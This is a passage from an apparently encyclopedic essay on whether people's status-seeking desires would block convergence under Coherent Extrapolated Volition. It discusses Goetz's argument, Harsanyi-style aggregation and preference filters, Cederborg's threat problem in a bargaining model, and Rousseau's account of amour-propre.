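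Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who debated the matter with Dai, imagined his idealized self as a ghost that can see the whole world but stands outside society. The ghost begins by caring about status as much as Carlsmith does. But nobody can promote or applaud it, and Carlsmith expected it to gradually lose interest in his standing, because it would see him as one creature among very many. Dai reasonably asked why he should imagine his own idealized self that way. Without an audience, the ghost has no pressure to impress anyone, which seems clearly to help it think honestly. But nearly everything in a life looks small from a great distance, including friendships, so choosing that viewpoint already favours the conclusion that the desire for status would fade.

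Critics of the status theory of morality complain that its supporters rarely define status and can make it explain anything, since people who talk about status are said to care about it and people who don't are said to be hiding it. The critics also note that people can differ in their moral beliefs because they grew up in different cultures, and that groups can become extreme because their moderate members leave. These objections count against treating morality as nothing but a status game, but Dai's worry requires only that status sometimes decides which arguments people accept. Even then, the result depends on what a community rewards. A mathematician who craves fame can still produce a valid proof, because other mathematicians check it. Moral arguments have no comparable check, so the worry is more serious for them.

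### Whether the conflict prevents agreement

Several readers accepted that people's wishes for rank conflict but denied that this prevents agreement. One reply was that extrapolated people would understand the problem as well as Goetz did, see that not everyone can be first, and settle for something else. But knowing that a wish conflicts with other people's wishes doesn't remove it. Forty applicants for one job all know that only one can have it, and each still wants it. Reflection could lead them to accept a fair way of choosing, but that would be a compromise between people who want different things, not convergence.

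A stronger reply is that people who lose contests for status could still be far better off than anyone is today. In a simple model, a person's well-being is *a* + *wr*, where *a* is the value of everything in their life apart from rank, *r* is the number of people they stand above, and *w* is how much they care about each place. For a given number of people in a strict order, the values of *r* always add up to the same total, but *a* can rise for everyone. A person gains from a change whenever the increase in *a* is greater than *w* times the number of places they lose.

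Suppose Ann ranks first of three and *w* is 10, so she loses 20 by falling two places to last. If the new world offers her cures for disease and a much longer life, worth 30 to her, she is better off by 10. She would rather keep first place in the new world, but she prefers last place there to first place in the old one. The reply fails only for someone whose *w* is so large that no other good could make up for a lost place.

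Goetz's readers disagreed about how common such people are. One thought a middle-class person today lives far better than a king did in 4000 BC. Goetz made a wild guess that about 75% of people would say they would rather be the king, with a 50% confidence interval from 25% to 95%. Another reader offered Kim Jong Il, the ruler of North Korea, as someone who preferred power to the greater wealth that opening his country would bring. But Kim already had fine cognac and some 20,000 films, so he gave up little comfort for his power, and his case is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had had to give up much more.

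Another reader argued that nobody lets status dominate everything, because evolution doesn't produce large, complex differences between members of one species. This is plausible for complex mental mechanisms but less convincing for the strength of a single motive, since people can share a motive and differ greatly in how strongly they feel it. People who would give up everything else for rank are probably rare, but nobody in this debate had measured how rare.

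Even people who would gain from an outcome may resist it if they expect to get more by refusing. Goetz's opponents mostly compared the new world with the present one. A dictator might instead compare it with a world in which a powerful AI served him alone, and by that standard an arrangement that counted everyone equally would be a disaster for him.

Some readers thought Goetz had confused wishes with reflective preferences. They argued that people's stated desire for status is only a rough sign of what they would want after full reflection, which nobody can yet predict in detail. Goetz asked why wanting status was any more a mere wish than wanting an ice cream. His opponent answered that it was not, and that a friendly AI would not simply grant a request for ice cream either. That answer is consistent, but it gives no reason to expect the desire for status in particular to disappear. It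 lowers confidence equally in Goetz's prediction and in the prediction that reflection would remove the desire. Others held that only some of the brain's motives belong to the person, which raises the separate question of whether people disown a status motive once they notice it.

Goetz's argument therefore proves that an AI could not fully satisfy everyone if even two people kept strict and opposed desires for rank, but not that they would disagree about anything else. In the model, Ann, Ben and Cara all favour any change that raises *a* for each of them and keeps their order the same, however much they care about rank. They will disagree about changes that alter the order. If Ann wants to be richer than Ben, she could oppose a cure that only Ben needs, since it might let him work more and overtake her. Rivalry can therefore cause disagreement about matters that have nothing to do with rank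 in themselves, though not necessarily about all of them. Goetz's larger conclusion, that reconciling human values is hardly easier than reconciling all possible values, does not follow. A person who loves old cars and a person who loves being admired for them still both want to be healthy, to have friends and to avoid pain.

### Proposed settlements and their costs

One of several ways Goetz's readers suggested to deal with the wishes that remain was to create artificial people to fill the lower ranks. If every human had two dozen servants with minds of roughly human ability, humans would make up one in 25 of the population, and even the lowest-ranked human would be in the top 4%. If the servants were conscious, however, they would still bear the low status, unless their makers designed them not to mind it, which many people would find disturbing. The deference of servants who weren't conscious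 might be worth little. Fukuyama, following Hegel, similarly argued that a master wants recognition but gets it from a slave whose judgment he doesn't respect. The servants also wouldn't resolve the original conflict, because Ann, Ben and Cara would all rank above 72 servants but each would still want to rank above the other two.

Another suggestion was that everyone might agree to edit their own goals. Ann would give up her wish to be first on condition that Ben and Cara gave up theirs. This could work for people who value an end to the rivalry more than their chance of winning it, but it is harder to justify to someone who expects to win. If the AI edited that person's goals anyway, it would produce agreement by changing what people want, which Goetz said a friendly AI must not do. One reader proposed a milder version, in which the AI offers the change only to people who want status and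 wish they didn't. That avoids the objection but leaves out everyone who is content with their ambition.

A different proposal gave existing high-status people extra influence, because powerful people might otherwise stop anyone from building the system. The AI would pursue everyone's non-positional goals as far as possible and keep the present ranking for the positional ones. But this would make permanent whatever ranking existed when the system started, including the positions of dictators, and would encourage people to scramble for a better place before then. It would also satisfy no more wishes for rank than any other strict order, and would only determine whose wishes were satisfied.

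The last settlement was to divide the universe into equal shares and arrange each share as one person would like, with trade between them. Everyone could then have a great deal of whatever doesn't depend on other people, which might be all that someone who loves antique cars wants. Ann could fill her share with monuments to herself, but she could not make Ben admire them, and she would still mind if his share turned out more magnificent than hers. The arrangement sets a high minimum for everyone without granting anyone's wish to be first, so it comes close to leaving such wishes out of the collective result.

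## The view that conflicting desires should be left out of the collective result

People who can't agree about who should be first may still agree about much else. If Ann, Ben and Cara all want clean water and each wants to be first, an AI acting for them could supply the water and do nothing about the ranking. On this view, the impossibility that Goetz pointed out doesn't prevent a collective result, because the result only has to cover what people agree on.

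A procedure can leave out wishes for rank in two ways. It can count everyone's wishes, find that they give no joint answer, and take no action on them (silence), or its designers can remove such wishes before counting starts (exclusion). Unlike silence, exclusion doesn't depend on what people happen to want, but the designers need to justify disregarding those wishes.

### How CEV weighs wishes that interfere

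CEV acts only on wishes that cohere, meaning those with wide support and little strong opposition, so it mostly leaves conflicting desires out. Yudkowsky holds that stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy adds to the support for a wish, and that opposition should destroy coherence more easily than support creates it. Because strength matters as well as numbers, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%.

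Ann's wish to outrank Ben does badly by this standard. She supports it, Ben opposes it, and almost nobody else has a view. Even if she wants it far more than Ben minds, the standard calls for agreement among many people. But many people can share a wish for rank, as when 60% of a population want their own ethnic group to stand above a minority. The coherence of that wish depends on how strongly the minority and everyone else oppose it. The rule therefore excludes rivalry between individuals more reliably than rivalry between groups.

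A wish also counts for less if it involves "muddle", Yudkowsky's word for self-contradiction. His example is someone who would not want a banana if they had one, but would complain if they had none. Ann's wish would be muddled if overtaking Ben made her feel guilty and want to be his equal again, while staying behind him made her resentful. The conflict between Ann and Ben is not muddle, because each can want to be above the other without self-contradiction.

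Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean the unpredictability that calls for keeping options open. Ann's extrapolated volition would show spread if, for example, she had a 30% chance of still caring about rank after reflection, depending on which friends she made along the way. If muddle and spread became too great overall, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

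Yudkowsky also set a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about. He imagined that people's very distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. It also takes a great deal of agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures, as "Put Ann first" would, and much less to rule out only a narrow range, as "Never let anyone set up hereditary castes" would.

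Ann might try to use the lower bar by asking the AI not to let Ben overtake her. Rephrasing her desire this way shouldn't help, because Ben comes out ahead in roughly half of all possible futures, so her request would rule out far too much. But the lower bar could do harm if she asked the AI to block one particular change, such as a cure that only Ben needs, because that request would rule out much less.

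Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi (2018), in *How status seeking may prevent Coasean bargaining*, show why a status seeker would make such a request. A has 10 and B has 20, and they can move to one of three arrangements, in which they would have 15 and 25, 25 and 25, or 30 and 25. Both would be richer in every case. But suppose B cares equally about his own money and his lead over A, so that his satisfaction is the average of the two. It starts at 15 and would rise to 17.5 in the first arrangement, but fall to 12.5 in the second and 10 in the third. B therefore refuses the two changes that create the most wealth, and in a negotiation between two people, his refusal is decisive. In CEV, one such objection would carry little weight, but millions of them, from comfortable people who felt as B does, might carry a good deal.

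Yudkowsky demoted these rules in the same paper. He realized that he had confused a pleasant world to live in with the procedure an AI should start from. The starting procedure only has to find out what people would want to replace it with. If every change to it required broad agreement, people might never get away from the programmers' first attempt, and they would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He therefore treated the rules about coherence and influence as possible features of a later world, and would allow them at the start only if they didn't cause this inertia. A large enough majority could then install a new procedure that ignored wishes for rank, or one that acted on them.

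*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and simpler description on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, recommends that the AI ignore the places where people's volitions don't cohere. Nearly everyone wants to avoid being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but people differ about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the deaths and leave the toppings alone. If people's volitions don't seem to cohere anywhere, the designers have probably chosen a bad definition of volition.

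Under this rule, who comes first is like a choice of pizza topping, except that people can't each choose their own rank. Arbital has a closer example, in which two people want juice and a helper can bring only one kind. If there is no kind they both like, the helper should look for one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. A coin flip would give Ann and Ben an equal chance of being ahead, which may be the most anyone can do for both of them.

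### When rank drops out of the total

Conflicting desires can also cancel out when they are added together. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a friendly AI should put everyone's utilities (numerical measures of how much they prefer each outcome) on a common scale and add them up. Otherwise, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, it could make a choice that is bad for everyone. If people's satisfaction with their rank always came to the same total, an AI that maximized the sum would have no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

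Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each get 2 points for coming first, 1 for coming second and 0 for coming third. Every ranking without ties then gives a total of 3. Now suppose Ann cares three times as much as Cara about each place, and Ben cares twice as much as Cara, so Ann's points count triple and Ben's count double.

| Order, first to last | Total with equal concern | Total with weights 3, 2 and 1 |
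|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 3 | 8 |
| Ann, Cara, Ben | 3 | 7 |
| Ben, Ann, Cara | 3 | 7 |
| Ben, Cara, Ann | 3 | 5 |
| Cara, Ann, Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Cara, Ben, Ann | 3 | 4 |

If people care about rank to different degrees, the AI does have a reason to prefer one order, and it would put Ann first because she wants first place the most. Putting utilities on a common scale doesn't prevent this. Suppose everyone's scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If Ann cares about little besides rank, while Cara also cares about her children and her music, rank will account for more of Ann's scale than of Cara's, so the AI would still give the best place to the person with the narrowest ambition.

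A different problem is that desires for rank may not cancel out when people can tie. If each person gets a point for everyone below them, a strict ranking of three people totals 3 and a three-way tie totals 0. An AI that maximized the total would create a hierarchy, though it wouldn't matter who was on top. If each person instead loses a point for everyone above them, a strict ranking totals −3 and a tie totals 0, so the AI would create equality. Desires for rank cancel out only if a tie with someone is worth exactly halfway between being above them and being below them.

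Desires for status are unlikely to cancel out if people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead. Suppose three people each gain 1 point for every person below them and lose 2 for every person above. First place gets 2, the middle gets −1 and last place gets −4. The total is −3 whoever holds each place, but 0 if all three are tied, so it matters a great deal whether anyone stands above anyone else.

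People may also mind losing a place more than they would enjoy gaining one. If each place lost takes away 2 points and each place gained adds 1, then swapping Ann in first place with Cara in last would take 4 points from Ann and give Cara 2, a net loss of 2. Swapping them back would also produce a net loss of 2, so the AI would keep whatever order already existed.

### Removing antisocial wishes before counting

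Harsanyi defended adding up what people want, but he excluded some desires. *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2020) quotes the two steps he proposed. He first replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have after careful reflection with all the relevant information. He then disregarded preferences that come from clearly antisocial attitudes, such as sadism, resentment or malice. The second step would be unnecessary if reflection always removed these attitudes, so Harsanyi evidently thought some might survive it.

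He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Without such a rule, simply adding up gains and losses can favour cruelty. If nine people would each gain 2 from watching the humiliation of a tenth, who would lose 10, the net gain is 8. If the nine people's pleasure doesn't count, the total is −10.

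The political theorist Robert Goodin called this practice "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. He distinguished filters on the wishes that go into a decision from limits, such as rights, on the decision itself. A right against public humiliation would protect the tenth person from that treatment, but the nine people's pleasure would still count in favour of any cruelty the right didn't cover. A filter on their wishes would give that pleasure no weight at all.

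A filter on rank desires would remove the differences in the table above, since all six orders would total 0 however much Ann cared about rank. It would also work against a majority that wanted to stand above a minority, where leaving out only conflicting desires might fail. But it could easily remove too much. If it deleted every feeling about rank, it would discard Cara's misery at being last along with Ann's pleasure at being first. A narrower filter could delete only the pleasure of being above others and keep the pain of being below them. With a loss of 1 point for each person above, a strict order would then total −3 and a tie 0, so the AI would have a reason to make people equal. The designers therefore have to decide which parts of the desire to remove, and that decision favours either indifference to hierarchy or equality.

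### What exclusion changes in practice

*Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares the two approaches in the case of income tax. It models people who care both about how much they consume and about how that compares with what others consume. A welfarist government respects both concerns, while a paternalist government ignores the concern with relative consumption, much as Goodin's filter would. Each chooses the income tax schedule that is best by its own standard. The resulting rules for marginal tax rates, the rates on an extra unit of income, are often very similar and sometimes identical. In the paper's numerical simulations, average tax levels and overall redistribution are often similar too.

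The similarity is surprising because the governments have different reasons for taxing, but a simplified case explains it. In this case, anyone who spends an extra 100 values 70 of it for its own sake and 30 because it moves them up relative to the average. The welfarist government counts the full 100 but subtracts the 30 that other people lose when the average rises. The paternalist government ignores both the spender's 30 and other people's losses. Both therefore value the extra spending at 70 and set a marginal tax of 30%, so that people choose between work and leisure based on that value.

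As in the first column of the table, some people's gains in standing match other people's losses, and the result again depends on people caring equally about standing. In a working-paper version, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2017) state that the rules are identical if people compare themselves with the average and all care equally about the comparison. This holds in the first-best case, where the government can observe everyone's earning ability. An earlier version, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2014), adds the case in which people compare themselves only with others of their own type, and notes that some differences remain when the government lacks that information.

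The two governments set different taxes when some people care more about rank than others. Suppose rank accounts for 50 of every 100 that Ann spends and 10 of every 100 that Ben spends, and the population average is 30. In the simplified case, the welfarist government taxes both at 30%, because their spending does the same harm to everyone else. The paternalist government taxes Ann at 50% and Ben at 10%, because it wants each to behave as if they didn't care about rank.

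Welfarist and paternalist governments can also differ when people compare themselves with foreigners. A national welfarist government counts its own citizens' gains in standing but not the foreigners' losses. Aronsson and colleagues find cases in which one kind of government would judge that people save too much and the other that they save too little. They also find that paternalist governments acting separately can reach the best result for the world as a whole, by their own standard, while welfarist governments typically can't. Gains and losses in rank cancel only if the sum includes everybody in the comparison. If an AI served Ann and Ben but not Cara, the equal points in the earlier example would total 3 with Cara last and only 1 with Cara first, so the AI would favor keeping her last.

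These results suggest that a government setting taxes may not need to decide whether rank desires deserve respect. They are less informative about a contest for a single first place, because a tax can reduce everyone's spending on status but doesn't settle which of three people should be first.

### The "selfish bastards" problem

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered how CEV might fail if most people turned out badly under extrapolation. He supposed that only 20% of people cared about fairness. The other 80% would not vote for anything that hurt themselves, but they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He refused to write a rule against this into the starting procedure, because another rule would add chances of error and might forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realized.

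Yudkowsky also questioned where such a rule would come from. Programmers who chose to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred would be relying on their own judgment that compassion is better. The extrapolation should itself pick up that judgment, as part of people's wish to be better. A filter is therefore unnecessary for desires that people would disown on reflection, and for any other desire it imposes the programmers' judgment. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to switch the system off before it took effect, but not to steer it. They could then try a different starting point, such as an idealized generic human with an initial push towards altruism, and he suggested a limit of about three tries.

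Arbital describes a later fallback that does include a filter. Its example is a population in which 90% would approve of owning artificial people as slaves, provided they were among the owners. The AI first works out everyone's CEV, then the CEV of those who contributed to the project, who can only approve or reject the first result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI recalculates everyone's CEV without the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare. The contributors vote again, and if they reject this result, the AI shuts down.

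The justification is that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds to complain when others disregard that part of them. This answers a tyrant better than an ambitious person. Fukuyama's pianist may care a good deal about rival pianists and would not ignore their interests if given unlimited power, so her ambition would pass the filter, though the tyrant's wish for conquest probably would not. The fallback therefore doesn't remove the desire for rank in general, and it introduces a new inequality because only the contributors vote on the result.

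### Whether this solves the problem or avoids it

An obvious objection is that any group agrees once its disagreements are left out. People in two warring nations all want oxygen, but it would be misleading to say that the nations agree. If people care enormously about rank, a result that covers only food, health and safety may omit much of what matters to them.

Defenders can reply that partial agreement is still worth having, and that how much it covers is an open factual question. Under Arbital's rule, agreement on almost nothing would be a reason to rethink the method. The complaint is more serious when rivalry affects what people want on other subjects, as it did when B refused to become richer. If many people resisted a medicine or an invention because it would help their rivals, the AI couldn't just set rank aside and act on everything else. It would first have to decide how much of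 the opposition came from rivalry. Exclusion handles this case better than silence does, but only if the AI can distinguish objections based on rivalry from honest doubts about the medicine.

One objection specific to exclusion is that ambition isn't malice. Harsanyi's examples, sadism, resentment and malice, all involve ill will, but a person can want to win without wishing anyone harm. Grolleau and colleagues similarly distinguish envy, status seeking and malice. In their account, envious people are behind and want to close the gap, status seekers are ahead and want to keep it, and malicious people enjoy others' pain itself.

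One way to test for malice is to ask whether Ann would be just as pleased to come first if Ben didn't mind coming second. If she would, his pain is not part of what she wants, although she still wants him to rank below her. If she would be disappointed, her desire is close to the ones that Harsanyi excluded. Most ordinary ambition passes this test and would still be counted. Some of it may not even be a desire for rank for its own sake. Aronsson and colleagues report Frank's point that families may need to match their neighbours' spending to live near good schools. Excluding this concern would disregard parents' wishes for their children's education.

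Some defenders of exclusion would accept that ambition is innocent and still leave it out, because Ann's wish to be above Ben can't give anybody else a reason to put him below her. That moral position is reasonable, but people can dispute it. When a questioner pressed Yudkowsky to protect certain rights whatever the majority wanted, he asked whether people would want to be subject to a small minority's idea of an inalienable right. The same could be asked about a small group of designers who thought that wishes for rank should never count.

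### Existing ranks and the cost of doing nothing

If the AI takes no action on rank, it also disadvantages people who are now at the bottom. Ann stays first and Cara stays last, and Cara might reasonably see this as a decision in Ann's favour. A commenter on Arbital made a similar point about resources. A dictator of the world who wanted to be fair could divide everything equally or leave everything as it was, and people would justifiably object to either. The commenter added that growth won't remove the difficulty, because many people have preferences about the world beyond their own lives, and acting on these uses resources that others want for something else.

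The reply is that the AI could leave open who ranks where and still act on the conditions in which people compete. Yudkowsky thought a good result would be a small set of background rules that everyone could understand, not a plan for every detail of individual lives. If most people's extrapolated values supported good schooling for every child and an end to hereditary privilege, the AI could bring about both without choosing between Ann and Cara. Ranks would then change as people competed. This reply depends on people agreeing about what fair competition requires, and those who are ahead have a motive to disagree.

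They might accept compensation. Grolleau and colleagues suggest bargaining over status to resolve deadlocks like the one between A and B. If an arrangement gives A 30 and B 25, A could pay B 4, leaving them with 26 and 29. B's satisfaction would then be 16, more than the 15 he started with, so he would agree. A would have 26 instead of 10, but would still be behind B and would have paid him in order to become richer. Such bargains can make everybody better off while preserving the original order.

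### Threats from people who want others harmed

Bargaining also raises the most alarming objection. Arbital suggests settling disagreements with a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates with different values negotiate as if in a parliament. Delegates can save their influence for the issues they care about most, which protects minorities. For example, a small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it if nobody else gained much from it. Similarly, a minority at the bottom of a caste system could concentrate its influence on abolishing it.

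Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals an advanced AI should have, noticed that this version of CEV gives a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. This happens because, in Bostrom's original proposal, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky worked through a case in which 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good.

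If an ordinary person values heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100, then failed negotiations give that person a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −100. The expected value is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so ordinary delegates would do better to accept 0 than to let negotiations fail. The 1% can therefore demand everything in return for not carrying out their threat, and the other 99% would be rational to agree.

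People who merely want to be first can make only much weaker threats. Suppose 1% of people are status seekers who, as dictators, would take the top places and reduce an ordinary person's life from 1 to 0.9. If negotiations failed, the outcome would be worth 0.999 to an ordinary person, so the status seekers could extract at most 0.001 from each. Desires for rank become dangerous in this procedure only when they include a wish to make others' lives terrible, as a tyrant's might.

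Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's point was more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. The designers could choose a less dangerous outcome for failed negotiations, or apply Harsanyi's filter to malicious wishes before the delegates met. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg instead proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to that person.

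Ann's wish to outrank Ben and her wish that he not get the cure he needs both refer to Ben, so under this remedy he would have a say in whether they counted. If that say amounted to a veto, he could block both, and Ann could block his wish to outrank her. The malicious 1% could no longer use other people's suffering as a threat. Yudkowsky's reason in 2004 for not building individual powers like this into the starting procedure was that a collective procedure can later give individuals these powers, whereas a procedure that starts with them may have no way to take them back. But someone who might end up in the hell that Cederborg describes has good reason to want the protection from the start.

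A veto would not block every desire about status. Ben has little reason to object if Ann wants him to respect her as an equal, or to admire her cooking when it deserves admiration. He might even agree to compete with her for first place if he thought the contest was fair.

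## Rousseau's amour-propre and the reform of the need for esteem

Some philosophers think that Ann's wish to be Ben's superior is a damaged form of a wish to be his equal. If so, it would be enough to redirect people's concern with their standing towards something everyone can have, rather than remove that concern or leave it out of the collective result. This idea comes from readings of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, an eighteenth-century Genevan philosopher who thought the need for esteem caused much of human misery but also some of humanity's best achievements.

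### Two kinds of self-love

Rousseau distinguished two kinds of self-love in a note to his *Discourse on the Origin and Foundations of Inequality among Men* (1755). Amour de soi, or love of oneself, is the natural concern every animal has for its own preservation. Amour-propre is the need for others to recognize one's worth relative to theirs. Rousseau thought that it arises only in society and inclines each person to value himself above everyone else.

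A hungry man who eats an apple satisfies his amour de soi, whatever his neighbour is eating. If he wants a better house than his neighbour's, and wants the neighbour to notice, his motive is amour-propre. Frederick Neuhouser, in *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008), explains that amour-propre is relative in two ways. People who have it want a certain standing compared with others, and that standing consists in what those others think of them. Someone who wanted to be the richest person in town but didn't care whether anyone knew would desire rank, but not out of amour-propre.

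In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Rousseau argued that amour-propre can never be content. People who prefer themselves to others also want others to prefer them, but the others prefer themselves too. This conflict doesn't require competition for a single first place. Even if nobody ranked Ann and Ben, Ann would want Ben to value her above himself, but Ben would value himself more.

Lovers demand less, since they want only to come before third parties in each other's eyes. If Ann and Ben love each other, both can have this. But if Ben and Cara both love Ann, at least one of them will be disappointed. Rousseau thought that rivalry and jealousy begin with such preferences.

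### How comparison becomes rivalry

The *Discourse* explains the growth of amour-propre through a history that Rousseau admitted was conjecture. In this history, the first humans lived alone and never compared themselves with one another. One might steal another's food without offending him, because people take offence at contempt rather than harm, and these humans had no concept of contempt.

Later, families settled in huts and neighbours gathered around a tree to sing and dance. Each person began to look at the others and wanted to be looked at in turn. The best singer, the strongest and the most eloquent won the most regard, which made them vain and scornful and left the others ashamed and envious. Soon everyone claimed a right to consideration. An insult could then hurt more than the injury that came with it, and people took cruel revenge.

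Rousseau nevertheless considered this the happiest period in human history. People made their own clothes, huts and bows, and didn't need anyone's help to live. A bad singer might envy a good one but didn't depend on him for food.

Farming and metalworking ended this independence because farmers needed iron and smiths needed grain. People divided the land, and differences in talent became large differences in wealth. The rich needed the services of the poor, who in turn needed their help. Because a good reputation now brought practical advantages, people had a reason to fake the qualities that others admired. They also wanted larger fortunes, less out of need than to set themselves above others, and secretly hoped to profit at others' expense.

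If Rousseau was right, comparison makes people vicious only when they depend on one another and have unequal power, and a society could change those conditions. But his account of history is weak evidence for this. Michael Locke McLendon argues in *Rousseau and the Minimal Self*, a conference paper, that Rousseau was really criticizing the Paris salons of his own day, where people prized individual talent, and that he projected their preoccupations onto early humans. Modern research has also found that status is correlated with reproductive success about equally among foragers and farmers, which suggests that status mattered a good deal before farming.

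### Amour-propre as a need for equal standing

Readers such as Allan Bloom and Ernst Cassirer took amour-propre to be the bad kind of self-love, and translators encouraged this reading by calling it vanity or pride. In a 1988 book, the philosopher Nicholas Dent argued that amour-propre is bad only when it is "inflamed", a word Rousseau had used once to describe it. In *Rousseau on Amour-Propre* (1998), Dent argues that the desire to stand above others is not essential to amour-propre. He holds that it properly leads people to claim the rank of a human being among others, which rules out subjugating anyone. On this view, amour-propre should be directed rather than suppressed.

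Dent also thinks that inflamed amour-propre defeats itself, as when a master seeks recognition from slaves he despises. This argument works better against tyrants than against ambitious people generally. Fukuyama's pianist, for example, wants other good pianists to recognize her as the best, and she can respect their judgment while hoping to surpass them.

John Rawls adopted Dent's reading in his *Lectures on the History of Political Philosophy*, published posthumously in 2007. He took the natural form of amour-propre to be a need for equal standing, which people are ready to grant to others in return. He supported this with a passage from Kant, who thought that people at first want only equal worth in the eyes of others, but gradually come to seek superiority because they worry that others are trying to get above them.

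The following example shows how much depends on whether Kant was right. Ann and Ben can each accept equality or strive to get ahead. The table shows Ann's satisfaction in each case.

| | Ben accepts equality | Ben strives |
|---|---|---|
| Ann accepts equality | 3 | 0 |
| Ann strives, and most wants equality | 2 | 1 |
| Ann strives, and most wants superiority | 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that Ben will accept equality. If Ann accepts it, she can expect 3*p*. If she most wants equality but strives anyway, she can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so she does better to accept equality whenever *p* is above one half. If she most wants superiority, striving gives her 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*, so she will strive however much she trusts Ben.

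In a competitive society where *p* is low, both versions of Ann strive. They would behave differently only if they had good reason to expect equal treatment. The amount of status-seeking in existing societies therefore doesn't show whether people want superiority for its own sake or would be content with equality.

Readers who accept Dent's general approach disagree about how far equality would satisfy amour-propre. Joshua Cohen holds that it is dangerous mainly when it becomes a wish to be better off than others, so the remedy is to make society more equal and to teach people to want equality. Neuhouser agrees that everyone needs equal respect but thinks they need more than that, because they also want love, and esteem for what is distinctive about them. In his view, the need for recognition is as basic as the need for food, and people who cannot meet it in good ways will dominate others,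 fake the qualities that win admiration, or give up their freedom for status. He therefore thinks a good society should let people seek recognition as the best at something.

The difference between Cohen and Neuhouser matters for convergence. If Cohen is right, a fully reformed amour-propre would not set people against each other, whereas on Neuhouser's view some competition for first place would remain even in a good society. Neuhouser doesn't think eliminating amour-propre would be better, since this would also destroy the basis of love and friendship.

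### Emile's education

Emile is an imaginary boy whose tutor controls nearly everything he experiences. The tutor first delays Emile's comparing himself with others. Rousseau thought that a child whom everyone obeys comes to see any resistance as rebellion and will even beat a table that gets in his way. Emile therefore learns mainly from things, which neither obey nor defy him. If he makes something and proudly says so, the tutor replies that the work is good and that it doesn't matter who did it.

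Delaying comparison with others doesn't prevent the desire for rank. As soon as the adolescent Emile compares himself with others, he wants to be first. Rousseau thought that whether this desire makes him kind or cruel depends on where he believes he stands and what he thinks is in his way.

The tutor therefore chooses carefully what Emile sees. A young man who starts out in fashionable society always meets and envies someone with better clothes or a better family, so the tutor shows Emile suffering first. Rousseau argued that people readily imagine themselves in the place of someone who suffers, but tend to envy someone who is happy. He also thought that people pity only misfortunes they think they could suffer themselves, which is why kings, who never expect to be ordinary men, have no pity for their subjects. The tutor therefore teaches Emile that he could lose his health or his money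 at any time. Later Emile reads that the emperor Augustus defeated all his rivals and still beat his head against the walls over his lost legions, and Emile doesn't want to change places with him.

This education partly adds a new desire to the old one. Emile comes to care about other people, and Rousseau wrote that amour-propre becomes virtue when a person extends it to others. But the education also satisfies the old desire. Emile enjoys pitying people partly because he notices that he is not suffering as they are, and he thinks he is happier than kings. That contentment still depends on comparison, and not everyone can be happier than the people around them. Rousseau saw that Emile might come to think himself wise and everyone else a fool. To prevent this, the tutor lets flatterers and card-sharpers trick him.

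Rousseau expected Emile to still want to be the fastest runner and the most skilful worker. But Emile would care little about advantages that exist only in other people's judgment, such as seeming cleverer or richer than someone else. His desire for rank is therefore mostly the same, but directed at better objects. He and another runner could both want to be the fastest, but neither would need to humiliate the other or pretend to be something he wasn't.

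It isn't clear that this kind of reform could happen through idealized reflection. The tutor shapes Emile's desires as they form, whereas Brandt and Railton start with adults who already have theirs. Helen, the surgeon who wants to head her department, might learn that a different childhood would have made her less competitive and still be just as competitive. The CEV clause about having "grown up farther together" is closer to what Rousseau describes, but the result would depend on who people grew up with. Rousseau's example also gives little evidence that such reform is possible. Neuhouser, whom McLendon quotes, points out that it requires an improbably wise tutor and a child cut off from his family.

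### Equal citizenship

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau proposed to change the conditions in which adults live. All citizens would take part in making the laws, and each law would apply to everyone. Ann could not vote for a privilege of her own, only for a rule that would treat Ben the same way. Rousseau expected her to go on caring most about herself. He argued that people want what is good for each citizen because every voter thinks of himself as one of them. He also held that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, or so poor that he had to sell himself. This would remove much of the dependence that, in the *Discourse*, makes esteem so dangerous.

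For respect, this is clearly an old desire with a new object. Ann still wants to count, and she now has a secure way to do so that Ben can share. Esteem is harder to reform in this way. McLendon argues that Rousseau wanted talented people to serve in the administration but stay largely out of public view, because celebrating them would make everyone else want the same superiority. Keeping them out of view would restrain the desire for distinction without changing it. Rousseau was not consistent about this, since he later advised Poland to reward service to the state with medals and public ranks.

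Rousseau also hoped that citizens would take pride in their country as well as in themselves. Ann and Ben can share this pride, which may reduce the rivalry between them. But if they want their country to be greater than its neighbours, the same conflict arises between nations, so patriotism would be a poor reform for a procedure that covers all of humanity. The problem doesn't arise with Emile, who learns to think of himself first as a human being.

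### From praise to praiseworthiness

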